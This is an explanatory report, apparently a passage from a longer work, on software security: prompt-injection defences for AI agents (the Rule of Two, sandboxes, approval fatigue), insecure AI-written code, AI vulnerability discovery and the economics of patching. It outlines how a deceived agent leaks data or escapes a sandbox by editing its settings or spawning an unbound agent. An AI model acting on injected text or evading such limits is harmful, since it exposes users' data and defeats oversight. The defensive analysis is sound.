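Restricting where the assistant can send messages is safer than relying on trusted senders, because the restriction works even after malicious text has reached the model. An attacker may take over a trusted friend's account, or the friend may unknowingly forward a malicious message.

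An agent with no access to private files can still leak private information. Meta describes a research assistant that browses the web in an isolated browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. The assistant still has the user's request, which is itself private if the user is looking up treatments for an illness or a competitor to buy. Meta recommends telling users how the agent might share their data.

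The Rule of Two permits an agent to change its properties partway through a session. It could search the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens company files. The switch has to be one-way, because text from the web remains in the session and could still influence the agent.

The retailer's assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' emails, looks up customers' orders and pays out money. Under Meta's rule, it shouldn't run unsupervised in that form. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege, which can make the assistant considerably safer.

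### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

Least privilege for an agent starts with its credentials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. If the retailer gives its assistant the same login as its customer-service staff, who can look up any customer, an attacker who deceives the assistant can do the same.

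When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, according to a rule David C relays from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the assistant handles a customer's email, it should be able to see only that customer's orders and do only what the customer could do on the retailer's website. The software has to identify the customer from a login or an order record, because the name in an email can be faked.

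The retailer can also put limits in the payment system, where the model can't change them. Suppose the system pays refunds only to the original card, caps each one at £30, and stops after £600 in a day. The retailer then knows it can lose at most £600 a day in refunds, whether 3 per cent of attacks succeed or all of them do. However, staff would have to handle larger refunds, and a rush of genuine complaints might use up the £600 before the day ends.

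A sandbox applies the same idea to an agent that runs programs. It is an enclosed environment that controls which files and network addresses those programs can reach. A developer using a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex in a sandbox might let it change files in a single project folder and download components from an approved site, while keeping passwords and personal documents out of its reach. If a malicious instruction in a downloaded component takes over the agent, the agent can ruin the project folder, which the developer can restore from a backup, but it can't read the passwords.

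Each opening in a sandbox needs the same scrutiny as a permission. If the approved site lets anyone create an account and receive uploads, a deceived agent could send the project's code to an attacker's account there. An agent that could edit the sandbox's settings, or start a second agent that isn't bound by those settings, would have no effective limits.

Records of an agent's attempted actions are also useful. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, so a burst of refused actions may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Firm limits help with this detection because they produce more refusals.

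### Approval fatigue

When no rule determines whether an action should be allowed, designers often have the system ask a person. CaMeL's interpreter may ask Maya to confirm an address, and Meta suggests human approval for agents that need all three properties. An informed person who reads each request carefully can catch attacks that no rule anticipated. But Meta warns that people may approve dangerous actions without thinking, as do Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who worry about "tired or overloaded human verifiers".

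Suppose the retailer's assistant asks a clerk to approve 200 actions a day, and one in 4,000 results from an attack. The clerk would see one bad request every 20 working days, after thousands of good ones. A clerk who clicked "Approve" without reading would be right 99.975 per cent of the time and would finish earlier. Microsoft had the same problem with Office macros, where people could dismiss the warning by clicking a single button.

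The most obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. If refunds under £30 to the original card need no approval, the clerk might see five requests a day and have time to read them. Each request should also include the facts needed to judge it. If Maya is asked only "Allow the assistant to send an email?", she has no reason to refuse. She could spot the possible fraud if the request were "Send budget.xlsx to an address found in meeting-notes.txt, which twelve people can edit?" CaMeL can supply these details because it tracks where each value came from, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that such tracking could make human checks more effective.

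Some agents can't rely on a person to approve their actions. Meta gives the example of a background process, where stopping for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta is researching whether a second AI system could supervise such agents. That might catch many attacks, but the supervisor would also be a language model reading text that an attacker may have written, so it would give weaker assurance than a fixed limit.

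### Adoption in products

By late 2026 the large developers were training their models against prompt injection and publishing test results, and some had also begun to restrict what their products can do. In March OpenAI described Safe Url, a protection in ChatGPT meant to stop a deceived model from leaking private information through a web address. A link can carry data in its text, so opening it may send a secret to whoever runs the site. According to Lang, OpenAI now thinks about prompt injection as it would about a fraudster manipulating an employee. A bank facing that risk trains its cashiers to spot fraud and also limits how much each cashier can pay out.

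Public accounts usually describe single protections like this one, so it is hard to know how many products use a design as strict as CaMeL. Developers have a commercial reason to avoid such strict designs, because customers buy general-purpose agents to handle tasks that nobody planned for, and the strongest protections rule out some of those tasks. A company that sells an agent for one job, such as sorting invoices, loses much less by adopting those protections.

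Developers who connect an agent to other companies' tools also have to work out which combinations are dangerous. Meta suggests that tools connected through protocols such as MCP could declare which of the Rule of Two's three properties they involve. An application could then automatically block a dangerous combination or require approval, which would protect even developers who had never heard of the rule.

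## AI that writes code and finds flaws

Developers now use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to write much of their new software. The models behind these agents often repeat mistakes that programmers have understood for decades. Security researchers use the same models to look for vulnerabilities in old software, and the models find mistakes of the same kind faster than people can repair them.

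### Code that works but isn't secure

People who ask for a program usually describe what it should do without mentioning how it might be attacked. Researchers test coding models with the same kind of request. For example, the task might be to write a function that unpacks an uploaded archive into a folder. A functional test checks that ordinary files arrive in the folder. A security test uploads an archive containing a file named `../../settings`, in which each `..` means "go up one folder", and checks whether the function overwrites a file outside the folder. A function that doesn't check file paths passes the first test but fails the second.

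*BaxBench* (2025), an early test of this kind, gave 11 models 392 tasks, made by combining 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. Each task was to write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Attacks succeeded against around half of the working programs, according to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026).

In October, researchers at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba published a harder test, the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026). It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks: filling in one function, writing a whole file, and building the project from scratch. Six coding agents produced working code for between 73.6 and 91.3 per cent of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of code that was both working and secure, at only 25.1 per cent. No agent avoided more than 12 per cent of the vulnerabilities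 in all three versions of the task, so an agent that includes a security check in one version often omits it in another.

Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) uses 200 tasks from 108 Python projects and compares models inside different coding tools. Endor Labs sells a security product for coding agents, but its results are similar. The last column below is the number of secure solutions divided by the number of working ones.

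| Coding tool and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% | 27% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |

Two models in the table tied for the most working code, but one wrote secure code more than twice as often as the other, so customers can't judge security by how well a program runs. An earlier study by Wessling, cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), found that newer and larger models were no safer than their predecessors, but judging by the table, that no longer seems to be true.

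These scores come from tasks where mistakes are easy to make, so they do not mean that three-quarters of all generated code is vulnerable. Endor Labs extended a benchmark that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) published in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*. Human programmers had originally written a vulnerable version for every task in that benchmark, so they would have scored zero.

A study of 7,703 AI-written files on GitHub, also cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, found weaknesses less often. Python had the highest rate, with a detectable weakness in 12.1 per cent of files. However, automatic scanners miss many weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reports a test of code from GitHub's Copilot in which a scanner found the expected weakness in 18 per cent of samples, while people reading the same code found it in 74 per cent. The true rate for everyday AI-written code is probably higher than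 12 per cent and lower than the benchmarks suggest.

Lack of knowledge only partly explains why models write insecure code. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured how well models understood secure-coding principles separately from how well they applied them. Models that understood the principles better wrote safer code, but they could still recognise a principle and fail to apply it. Zhao and colleagues found that agents' code remained insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

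Kern made the same complaint about training human programmers. Google's safe database functions should help AI agents too, because unsafe code doesn't compile. An agent can then correct the code within seconds, and nobody has to remember to ask for security. The benchmarks mostly tested agents with ordinary languages and libraries, so they don't show how much such functions would help.

### Lovable's open databases

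Lovable, a Swedish service, builds web applications from a description in plain language, so many of its customers can't read the code they receive. In 2025 its applications usually stored their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. Code in the visitor's browser sent requests straight to the database, using a key that anyone could copy from the web page. This design is safe only if the database checks who may see each row of a table, a feature called row-level security:

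```sql
create table clients (owner uuid, phone text);
-- anyone with the public key can read every row

alter table clients enable row level security;
-- now visitors can't read any row

create policy "own rows" on clients
  for select using (auth.uid() = owner);
-- each user can read only their own rows
```

Supabase turned the feature on automatically for tables that people created by hand in its control panel, but not for tables that programs created with commands. AI tools use commands, so the customers who most needed the safe default did not get it.

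Matt Palmer, who worked for the rival service Replit, scanned 1,645 Lovable applications that spring and found that 170, about 10 per cent, exposed data to strangers (CVE-2025-48757). Lovable disputed the CVE record, arguing that each customer was responsible for protecting their own application's data. The joint guidance of 2023 was written to end that arrangement, which is especially hard to defend when customers pay for the service because they can't write the application themselves. Lovable had added a security scan, but Palmer found that it checked only whether access rules existed, not whether they were correct.

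A safer platform would enable row-level security on every new table, however the table is created. The customer would then see an empty list in the new application and ask the AI to fix it. As Glaser argued in 1965, people quickly notice when a system wrongly refuses them access. The AI might still respond by writing a rule that lets everyone in, so the platform should also warn about such rules. Even without a warning, the data would be exposed only if someone wrote a bad rule, whereas in 2025 forgetting a line was enough to expose it.

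### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asking the model to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Each copy read the code, ran experiments and wrote a report with a demonstration of the attack. Another copy then filtered out trivial findings.

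The oldest flaw they reported was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. It concerned TCP, the rules by which computers number the data they send so that they can resend any that gets lost. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, the stretches of data that the other computer has not yet confirmed. When a confirmation arrives, OpenBSD deletes the gaps it fills and may add a new one at the end of the list. An attacker could send a confirmation that made OpenBSD delete the only gap in the list and then attach a new gap to the deleted one, which crashed the machine.

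That should have been impossible, because the confirmed stretch would have to start at or before the beginning of the gap but also after the highest byte already confirmed, which comes later. But TCP's numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by taking the shorter way round. Suppose the gap begins at 12 o'clock and the highest confirmed byte is at 2. Seven o'clock then counts as before 12, because going back five hours from 12 is shorter than going forward seven. It also counts as after 2, because going forward five hours from 2 is shorter than going back seven. Genuine numbers are always close together, but OpenBSD never checked that the start of the stretch was close to the others, so an attacker could meet both conditions by choosing a number about halfway round.

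OpenBSD is known for leaving unneeded services off by default, but that could not have helped here, because a machine can hardly use the internet without TCP. A memory-safe language such as Rust would have helped only partly. Rust makes the programmer decide how to handle an empty list, but a programmer who was sure the list could never be empty might have told the program to stop, which would also have crashed the operating system.

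OpenBSD has patched the flaw. One of about a thousand runs found it, and together the runs cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other problems. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, which appears only if a frame contains 65,536 slices. Real videos use a handful per frame, which may be why years of automated testing with random files had missed it. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to use in an attack.

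Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. After a month, they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical in severity (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

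Google had started earlier on a smaller scale. Its Big Sleep agent found a flaw in the SQLite database in 2024, and by August 2025 Google had announced 20 flaws the agent had found in open-source software. OpenAI's best-known discovery, made public in October 2026, was of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. Several AI tools, including OpenAI's, had found them earlier that year. OpenAI called the discovery "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory", as Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell*.

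### How many of the findings hold up

Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes the results. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
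| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws already reported and flaws the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because no attacker could reach them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without this review.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked an earlier version of the data for the security firm VulnCheck. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of findings high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3 per cent that way. But Carlini and colleagues had found that contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. The maintainers are probably the better judges, because they know how people use their software. Garrity recalls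 that Mythos reported five findings in curl, a common tool for transferring data, and that curl's lead developer accepted one as a vulnerability. He also found that Anthropic's summary gave 421 patched flaws while its detailed record showed 202.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic withheld details and that almost nothing had been patched. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is sound, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, and it has published a fingerprint of each report so that outsiders can later check that the report wasn't altered. But later results support Schneier on how widely the skill has spread. The top score in November on Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a test of finding and patching bugs, was 80.36 per cent, and a model that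 cost five cents a task, which attackers can afford, scored 75.36 per cent.

Most of the reported flaws are probably real, but the number of serious ones is perhaps half what Claude's ratings suggest. Even so, there are far more flaws than people are fixing.

### The strain on those who patch

In late August, by Garrity's account, Anthropic's summary showed 26,153 possible vulnerabilities and 421 patches. Over the next ten weeks or so, Claude found about 170 more possible vulnerabilities a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need about four years to patch the 4,458 findings they had received but not yet patched. This estimate is rough because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, some of the reports are wrong, and many had only just arrived. But several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design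 patches, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw.

Companies have fixed their own code much faster than open-source projects have. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security product, customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this is largely because companies can assign their own staff to the work, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

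The PHP flaws show that repairs can be slow for reasons other than a shortage of labour. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that an outside audit found one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's security team could not agree on a repair, because each option risked breaking existing websites, slowing them down or forcing changes to many separate extensions. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work stalled for months at a time. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws after AI-assisted reviews, and the full danger became clear. PHP's developers made the repair their top priority, but it still took ten weeks.

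Governments and companies took websites offline on 21 October, the day the patches were released, according to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026). Older versions of PHP no longer receive updates, and Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched. The discovery may have left those systems less safe, because attackers can study a patch to learn what flaw it fixes. AI also makes this easier. Claude Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched into a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

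Hasty patching also causes damage. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the US National Security Agency's internal network for classified messages failed on 17 November, and that the disruption lasted three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". The NSA failure was one of several outages that month, including one at Microsoft and a network fault that grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were linked. Only the NSA outage is good evidence of the strain that patching causes. Administrators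 who hear about it may well wait longer before installing the next urgent patch.

CISA has responded by telling defenders to be selective about which flaws they fix. In July it gave federal agencies new repair deadlines based on risk factors such as whether a machine is reachable from the internet and whether attackers can automate the attack. At the end of September it stopped publishing its weekly list of new vulnerabilities, which had run since 2004, as Geller (2026) reports in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*. The policy makes sense if attackers use only about 1.4 per cent of flaws, as VulnCheck estimates. But customers must still choose which flaws to leave open, and an attacker using AI can quickly make those choices out of date.

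Paying maintainers would address the problem more directly. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced in May that it had won a grant for a security team through Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source security. After October, the foundation also changed its procedures so that its leaders would hear sooner when the fix for a serious flaw was stuck.

### Repairing flaws or removing classes

Carlini and colleagues expect that making flaws easier to find will favour defenders in the end. When automated fuzzing tools first spread, people feared that attackers would gain most from them, and attackers did use them. But fuzzing later became a routine part of defence, and major open-source projects now run it constantly. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to work through the old flaws and then catch new ones before the code ships, though they warn that the transition may be "tumultuous".

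Zabierek and Lord draw the opposite lesson: makers should stop making these familiar mistakes, because asking customers to patch ever faster "can't keep pace".

Anthropic's published findings give Zabierek and Lord some support. Of the 95 public CVE records in its November list, about two-thirds are memory errors, such as out-of-bounds writes and use-after-free, which memory-safe languages mostly prevent. But the search was biased towards these errors, which Carlini and colleagues chose partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically, with no false alarms. The remaining third includes flaws that changing languages would not have prevented, such as one in the wolfSSL encryption library that let an attacker forge a bank website's certificate.

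Mythos also found a memory error in a program that was written in a memory-safe language and keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The error was in an unsafe operation, as was the one memory-safety flaw in Android's Rust code. Mythos could not turn the error into a working attack.

Fixing flaws one at a time could still work if AI learned to patch them as quickly as it finds them. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 planted flaws without human help and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. In October 2025 Google said that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, all reviewed by people. Models have improved since then, so writing a patch is now seldom the hardest part. The maintainer still has to make sure that the patch breaks nothing, and the customer has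 to install it. Better models also would not have removed the choice PHP's developers faced between a safer language and compatibility with old websites.

Google also used CodeMender for something closer to secure by design. The agent added annotations to libwebp, an image library, that make the compiler insert checks on the size of each block of memory. Attackers had exploited a buffer overflow in libwebp in 2023, and Google says the checks would have made that flaw, and most other overflows in the annotated code, unexploitable. Annotating a large old program this way, or translating it to Rust, used to be too tedious. AI can make it easier to remove a whole class of flaws as well as to find individual ones.

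The optimistic view is already fairly convincing for browsers and cloud services that have paid staff and automatic updates, and Firefox's 271 repairs are the best example. It is much weaker for volunteer projects, and for routers and old web servers that nobody updates. Writing code faster can also cancel out the benefit of repairing it faster. In the decay model described earlier, if AI triples both the number of new flaws each year and the share that people repair, the number of flaws in use stays the same. Makers therefore need to reduce the flaws in new code, including code that AI writes, however good the search for flaws becomes.

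### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can give stronger assurance than any search for flaws, because a search can miss some. The programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For the router's packet parser, the specification might require that no packet can make the program write outside its memory. Someone then writes a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification, and a fairly small program called a proof checker verifies every step.

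The OpenBSD flaw illustrates the benefit of machine-checked proof. Reviewers could overlook it for 27 years because triggering it required numbers that only an attacker would send. A proof checker would have rejected any proof that the code never writes to a missing entry until someone either ruled out those numbers or handled them.

Such proofs have been rare because they take so much work. In 2009, researchers completed one for seL4, the core of an operating system. They spent about 20 person-years on some 8,700 lines of C, including the time spent developing their methods. Later projects have concentrated on small components that many products share. Firefox contains encryption code with machine-checked proofs, and Microsoft uses a tool called EverParse to generate verified parsers for network traffic in its cloud.

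AI could lower the cost of proving that code meets its specification, because a model can attempt thousands of proofs and a checker will reject the wrong ones. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, ordinary language models produced code with a valid proof for 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in a version of Rust called Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Most of the tasks were small, but models have since become much better at long machine-checked proofs, so the scores understate their current ability.

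As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the part most likely to be wrong. A checker can confirm that Lovable's database obeys its access rules, but if those rules let everyone read the table, the data will still be public. A model that writes the specification and the code may omit the same requirement from both. A person has to read the specification, but few companies have one for an ordinary business application whose features change every week. Parsers, encryption libraries and code that checks permissions are better candidates for proof, because their purpose is stable and one proved version can replace the same risky code in thousands of products.

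## Why software makers adopt the principles slowly

Programmers knew how to prevent SQL injection, and device makers knew how to give each unit its own password, years before most of them did so. Ignorance therefore explains little of the delay. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed perverse incentives at least as much as technical failings. He argued that the people who could protect a system often don't suffer when it fails.

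Anderson's first example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud. The countries' banking systems differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that banks choose security measures more carefully when they bear the losses.

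### Rewards for shipping first

Three features of software markets reward speed. A product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, the first copy costs far more to make than later ones, and customers who have built their work around a product find it expensive to leave. Together these tend to give one company most of the market, so a maker gains more by releasing a product early than by making it sound. Anderson described the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and called it perfectly rational in many markets.

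A new platform also has to attract programmers to build on it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson used this to explain why Microsoft shipped Windows 95 with little or no security support. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic first released without login rules, is a more recent case.

### A market for lemons

Software makers would gain less from releasing products quickly if buyers could see which products were safe. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to show what can happen when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose the cars' value to their owners is spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and any buyer would value a car at one and a half times as much as its owner does. Only the owners know which cars are good. At a price p, owners sell only cars worth p or less to them, so the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4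 to a buyer. Nobody will pay p for something worth 3p/4, whatever p is, so no cars are sold, even though each could have been sold at a price that benefited both sides.

Software makers differ from car owners because they choose what quality to produce. Suppose an ordinary security camera costs £34 to make and a safer one costs £42. Buyers who could tell them apart would pay £40 for the ordinary camera and £55 for the safer one. The extra safety is worth £15 and costs £8, so the safer camera ought to win. But the two look the same in the shop, so buyers offer a price based on the average camera:

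| Share of cameras that are safer | Price buyers will pay | Profit on an ordinary camera | Profit on a safer camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £47.50 | £13.50 | £5.50 |
| 20% | £43.00 | £9.00 | £1.00 |
| 10% | £41.50 | £7.50 | −£0.50 |
| 0% | £40.00 | £6.00 | −£2.00 |

The ordinary camera always earns £8 more than the safer one, so makers switch to it one after another. Each switch lowers the price a little for everybody, until the last safer camera loses money and disappears. Competition would speed this up, because makers of ordinary cameras could cut their price to just above £34.

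Real markets are less bleak than the model implies. Well-known brands of connected device are more likely than obscure ones to have a policy on reporting flaws, presumably because they have a reputation to protect. Akerlof expected private institutions to arise and recover some of the lost trade, and brand names are one of them. The model therefore fits an unbranded camera sold on an online marketplace much better than it fits Microsoft.

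### Losses that fall on other people

A trustworthy label would let the safer camera sell in that example, but only because its owner gets the whole £15 of benefit. If the owner got £3 and the other £12 went to strangers whom a botnet would otherwise attack, even a fully informed buyer would refuse to pay £8 more. Anderson credits the economist Hal Varian with the same point about personal computers: people who would happily spend $100 to protect themselves wouldn't spend $1 to stop criminals using their machines against Amazon.

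Better information helps when the buyer is the victim of insecure software, as with a password manager. When the victims are strangers, as with Mirai, somebody has to require the safer design or make the maker pay for the damage.

### What buyers can find out

Even the buyer of a password manager has no dependable measure of how secure it is. In *No Silver Bullet*, Asadi, Biering and colleagues (2025) studied how Danish software firms try to reassure business customers. They interviewed 16 practitioners from 15 small and medium-sized firms, then discussed the findings with six of them in a workshop.

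Large customers asked for certificates, audit reports, or answers to questionnaires of 75 to 300 questions, while small customers asked for little or nothing. One supplier refused to get a certificate for a small customer unless the customer paid for it. Another supplier asked customers to explain questions it didn't understand, and several times they admitted they didn't know what they were asking.

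These demands do influence suppliers. One firm lost a sale because the customer's data protection officer insisted on a certificate. But certificates mostly describe how a company works, so the buyer still has to trust that the company's programmers follow the procedures. At another firm, customers stopped asking questions once they saw that PwC, a large accounting firm, had audited it. A supplier can therefore gain more from an audit by a respected firm than from rewriting a risky parser.

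Anderson also distrusted assessments that the maker pays for. Under an early American scheme, the government tested the products it meant to buy. European governments later let makers pay commercial laboratories, which gave each maker a reason to look for the most lenient one. Makers will hire their own assessors under the Cyber Resilience Act too, so the rigour of the assessments will depend heavily on whether governments withdraw authorisation from lenient assessors. Anderson saw the lack of such penalties as a probable cause of the earlier failures.

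### Extra charges for single sign-on

Some makers have a reason to keep security out of their basic products even when it would cost little to include. Anderson quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who asked in 1849 why railways ran third-class carriages without roofs. Roofs were cheap, but the railways left them off so that passengers who could afford second class wouldn't travel in third.

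Makers of business software often reserve single sign-on (one login for many programs) for their most expensive plan. Toolradar's *The SSO Tax Is Real* (2026) covers the published prices of 5,191 products. Of the 1,112 that offered single sign-on, 61 per cent included it only in the most expensive plan. The figure was 68 per cent of 290 products for audit logs, but 17 per cent for analytics, an everyday feature. Toolradar is a commercial comparison site that searched pricing pages for keywords, so it will have misread some of them, but the gap between security and everyday features is too large to be explained by those errors.

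The volunteer-run site sso.tax lists software that costs more with single sign-on. In January 2026, the document editor Overleaf cost $179 a year per user without it and $359 with it. In November 2025, the automation service n8n cost $60 a month without it and $960 with it. Many other entries are years old, and the more expensive plans usually include other features. The site's owner accepts a surcharge of about 10 per cent to cover support, but considers anything much higher a way to exploit customers who have no good alternative.

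The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2020), in *Site of Shame*, replied that makers know perfectly well who needs single sign-on: businesses with revenue and staff. Charging them more has a reasonable economic defence. Suppose a service has 900 small customers paying $10 a month and 100 large ones paying $30 for a plan with single sign-on. It earns $12,000 a month. To earn the same from a single plan, it would have to charge everyone $12. Small customers who don't want single sign-on would then pay $2 more a month for a feature they don't use, while those who do want it would save $18. The single plan seems the better bargain because stolen passwords also harm a company's own customers and suppliers, but the large customers' fees do keep the basic plan cheaper.

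Removing the extra charge for single sign-on wouldn't be enough to get small firms to use it. CISA's *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024) draws on focus groups with software makers, auditors and small firms. Makers thought their instructions were adequate, but customers, including technically experienced ones, reported gaps and errors that took repeated support requests to resolve. Some customers had old programs that couldn't accept single sign-on without an expensive upgrade. Livingston and Lord argue in *Why SMBs Don't Deploy Single Sign On (SSO)*, written for CISA, that security shouldn't be "priced as a luxury good", but they also ask makers to make single sign-on easier to set up.

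### Old code and customers who depend on it

Anderson's theory explains more about why makers ship insecure products than about why they struggle to repair them later. A large part of the difficulty is that security changes can break compatibility with customers' existing programs. If moving to a rival would cost a customer $5,000, the maker can keep that customer even when the rival is somewhat cheaper or better. But if a security change forces the customer to spend $5,000 rewriting old programs, staying costs as much as leaving, and the maker loses the advantage that made the product profitable.

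Customers blame the software maker when a security change breaks their work, but those whom the change would save from an attack don't know who they are, so they don't complain when it is delayed. This helps to explain why Snowflake kept extending its deadlines for multi-factor authentication, and why Microsoft briefly withdrew its block on Office macros. PHP's developers had no licence fees to lose, but they also hesitated for fear of breaking existing websites.

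### Skills and management attention

Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter interviewed 19 managers, architects and developers from 12 companies in Germany for *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025) and identified 13 obstacles. Interviewees most often mentioned the complexity of security (12 mentions), followed by constant change (8), high costs (7), and missing or unsuitable processes, extra workload and lack of awareness (6 each). One manager said that customers never say they don't need security, but prioritize features when they have to choose.

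Only three interviewees named a shortage of experts, though Mattukat and colleagues heard it implied in other interviews. One manager said nobody at the company was an expert and that staff had learned about security on the side. It is much easier for such a company to switch on a safe default that someone else built than to design one. The sample is too small to rank the obstacles reliably, and interviewees may find it easier to blame complexity than their own managers' choices.

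*An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues, 2025) gives a more encouraging picture. Security researchers asked about industry commonly assumed that companies don't use security-by-design techniques. But in interviews with 26 practitioners from 15 companies, all but one said their company followed some form of security by design, and 17 reported threat modelling, usually a lightweight version. Formal methods were mostly confined to regulated fields such as cars and medical devices.

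The researchers' assumption was evidently too pessimistic, but "some form" is a broad description. Most of these companies thought about security early without following a specific process, and 22 interviewees said security came after functionality. "Functionality, performance, security. That's the order," a developer of property software told them. Hermann and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts, so the companies may be better than average. They also couldn't inspect anyone's code, so the companies may be less careful than they claim.

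Twenty of the 26 respondents said their companies relied on the safe practices of popular frameworks and cloud providers. This is a strong reason to focus on the makers of those tools, because one safer default at a cloud provider can protect the products of thousands of companies that have no security specialist and no customer asking for one.

### Making software companies liable

Software licences commonly disclaim liability for preventable losses, which gives makers less reason to prevent them. The Biden administration's national cybersecurity strategy, published on 2 March 2023, proposed to shift liability onto companies that fail to take "reasonable precautions to secure their software" (quoted by NCJA, a criminal-justice association). Under the proposal, Congress would stop makers from escaping liability by contract and set higher standards for software in certain high-risk uses.

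The strategy also proposed a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that develop and maintain their software securely. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the administration accepted that even the best security programme can't prevent every flaw. It suggested basing the protection partly on NIST's framework of secure development practices. A careful company would then have a defence if attackers found a flaw it had missed.

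Chertoff Group, a security consultancy, called the prospects for legislation "uncertain at best" at the time. Congress had passed no such law by March 2026, when the Trump administration published its own cybersecurity strategy. BISI's *Trump's Cyber Strategy* describes it as a reversal of the earlier policy, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists its approach to regulation among the clearest departures from the 2023 strategy. CFO Dive quotes the new strategy's promise to "address liability", which appears in a sentence about reducing the burden on companies. The promise could equally mean protecting software makers from lawsuits or exposing them to more.

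The main argument for liability is Anderson's cash-machine example, in which the bank, unlike the customer, could improve the machines. Liability also leaves the choice of method to the maker, who knows the product best. Schneier (2023), in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy*, wrote that he had advocated liability since at least 2003.

Opponents of liability worry that it would make software companies more secretive. Ryan Kalember, an executive at Proofpoint, said that the threat of liability "will always discourage transparency" (Reed, 2023). The objection is serious because customers and researchers depend on makers to publish accurate CVE records, and a company that expects a lawsuit will ask its lawyers before describing a flaw. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by limiting liability protection to companies that disclose flaws promptly.

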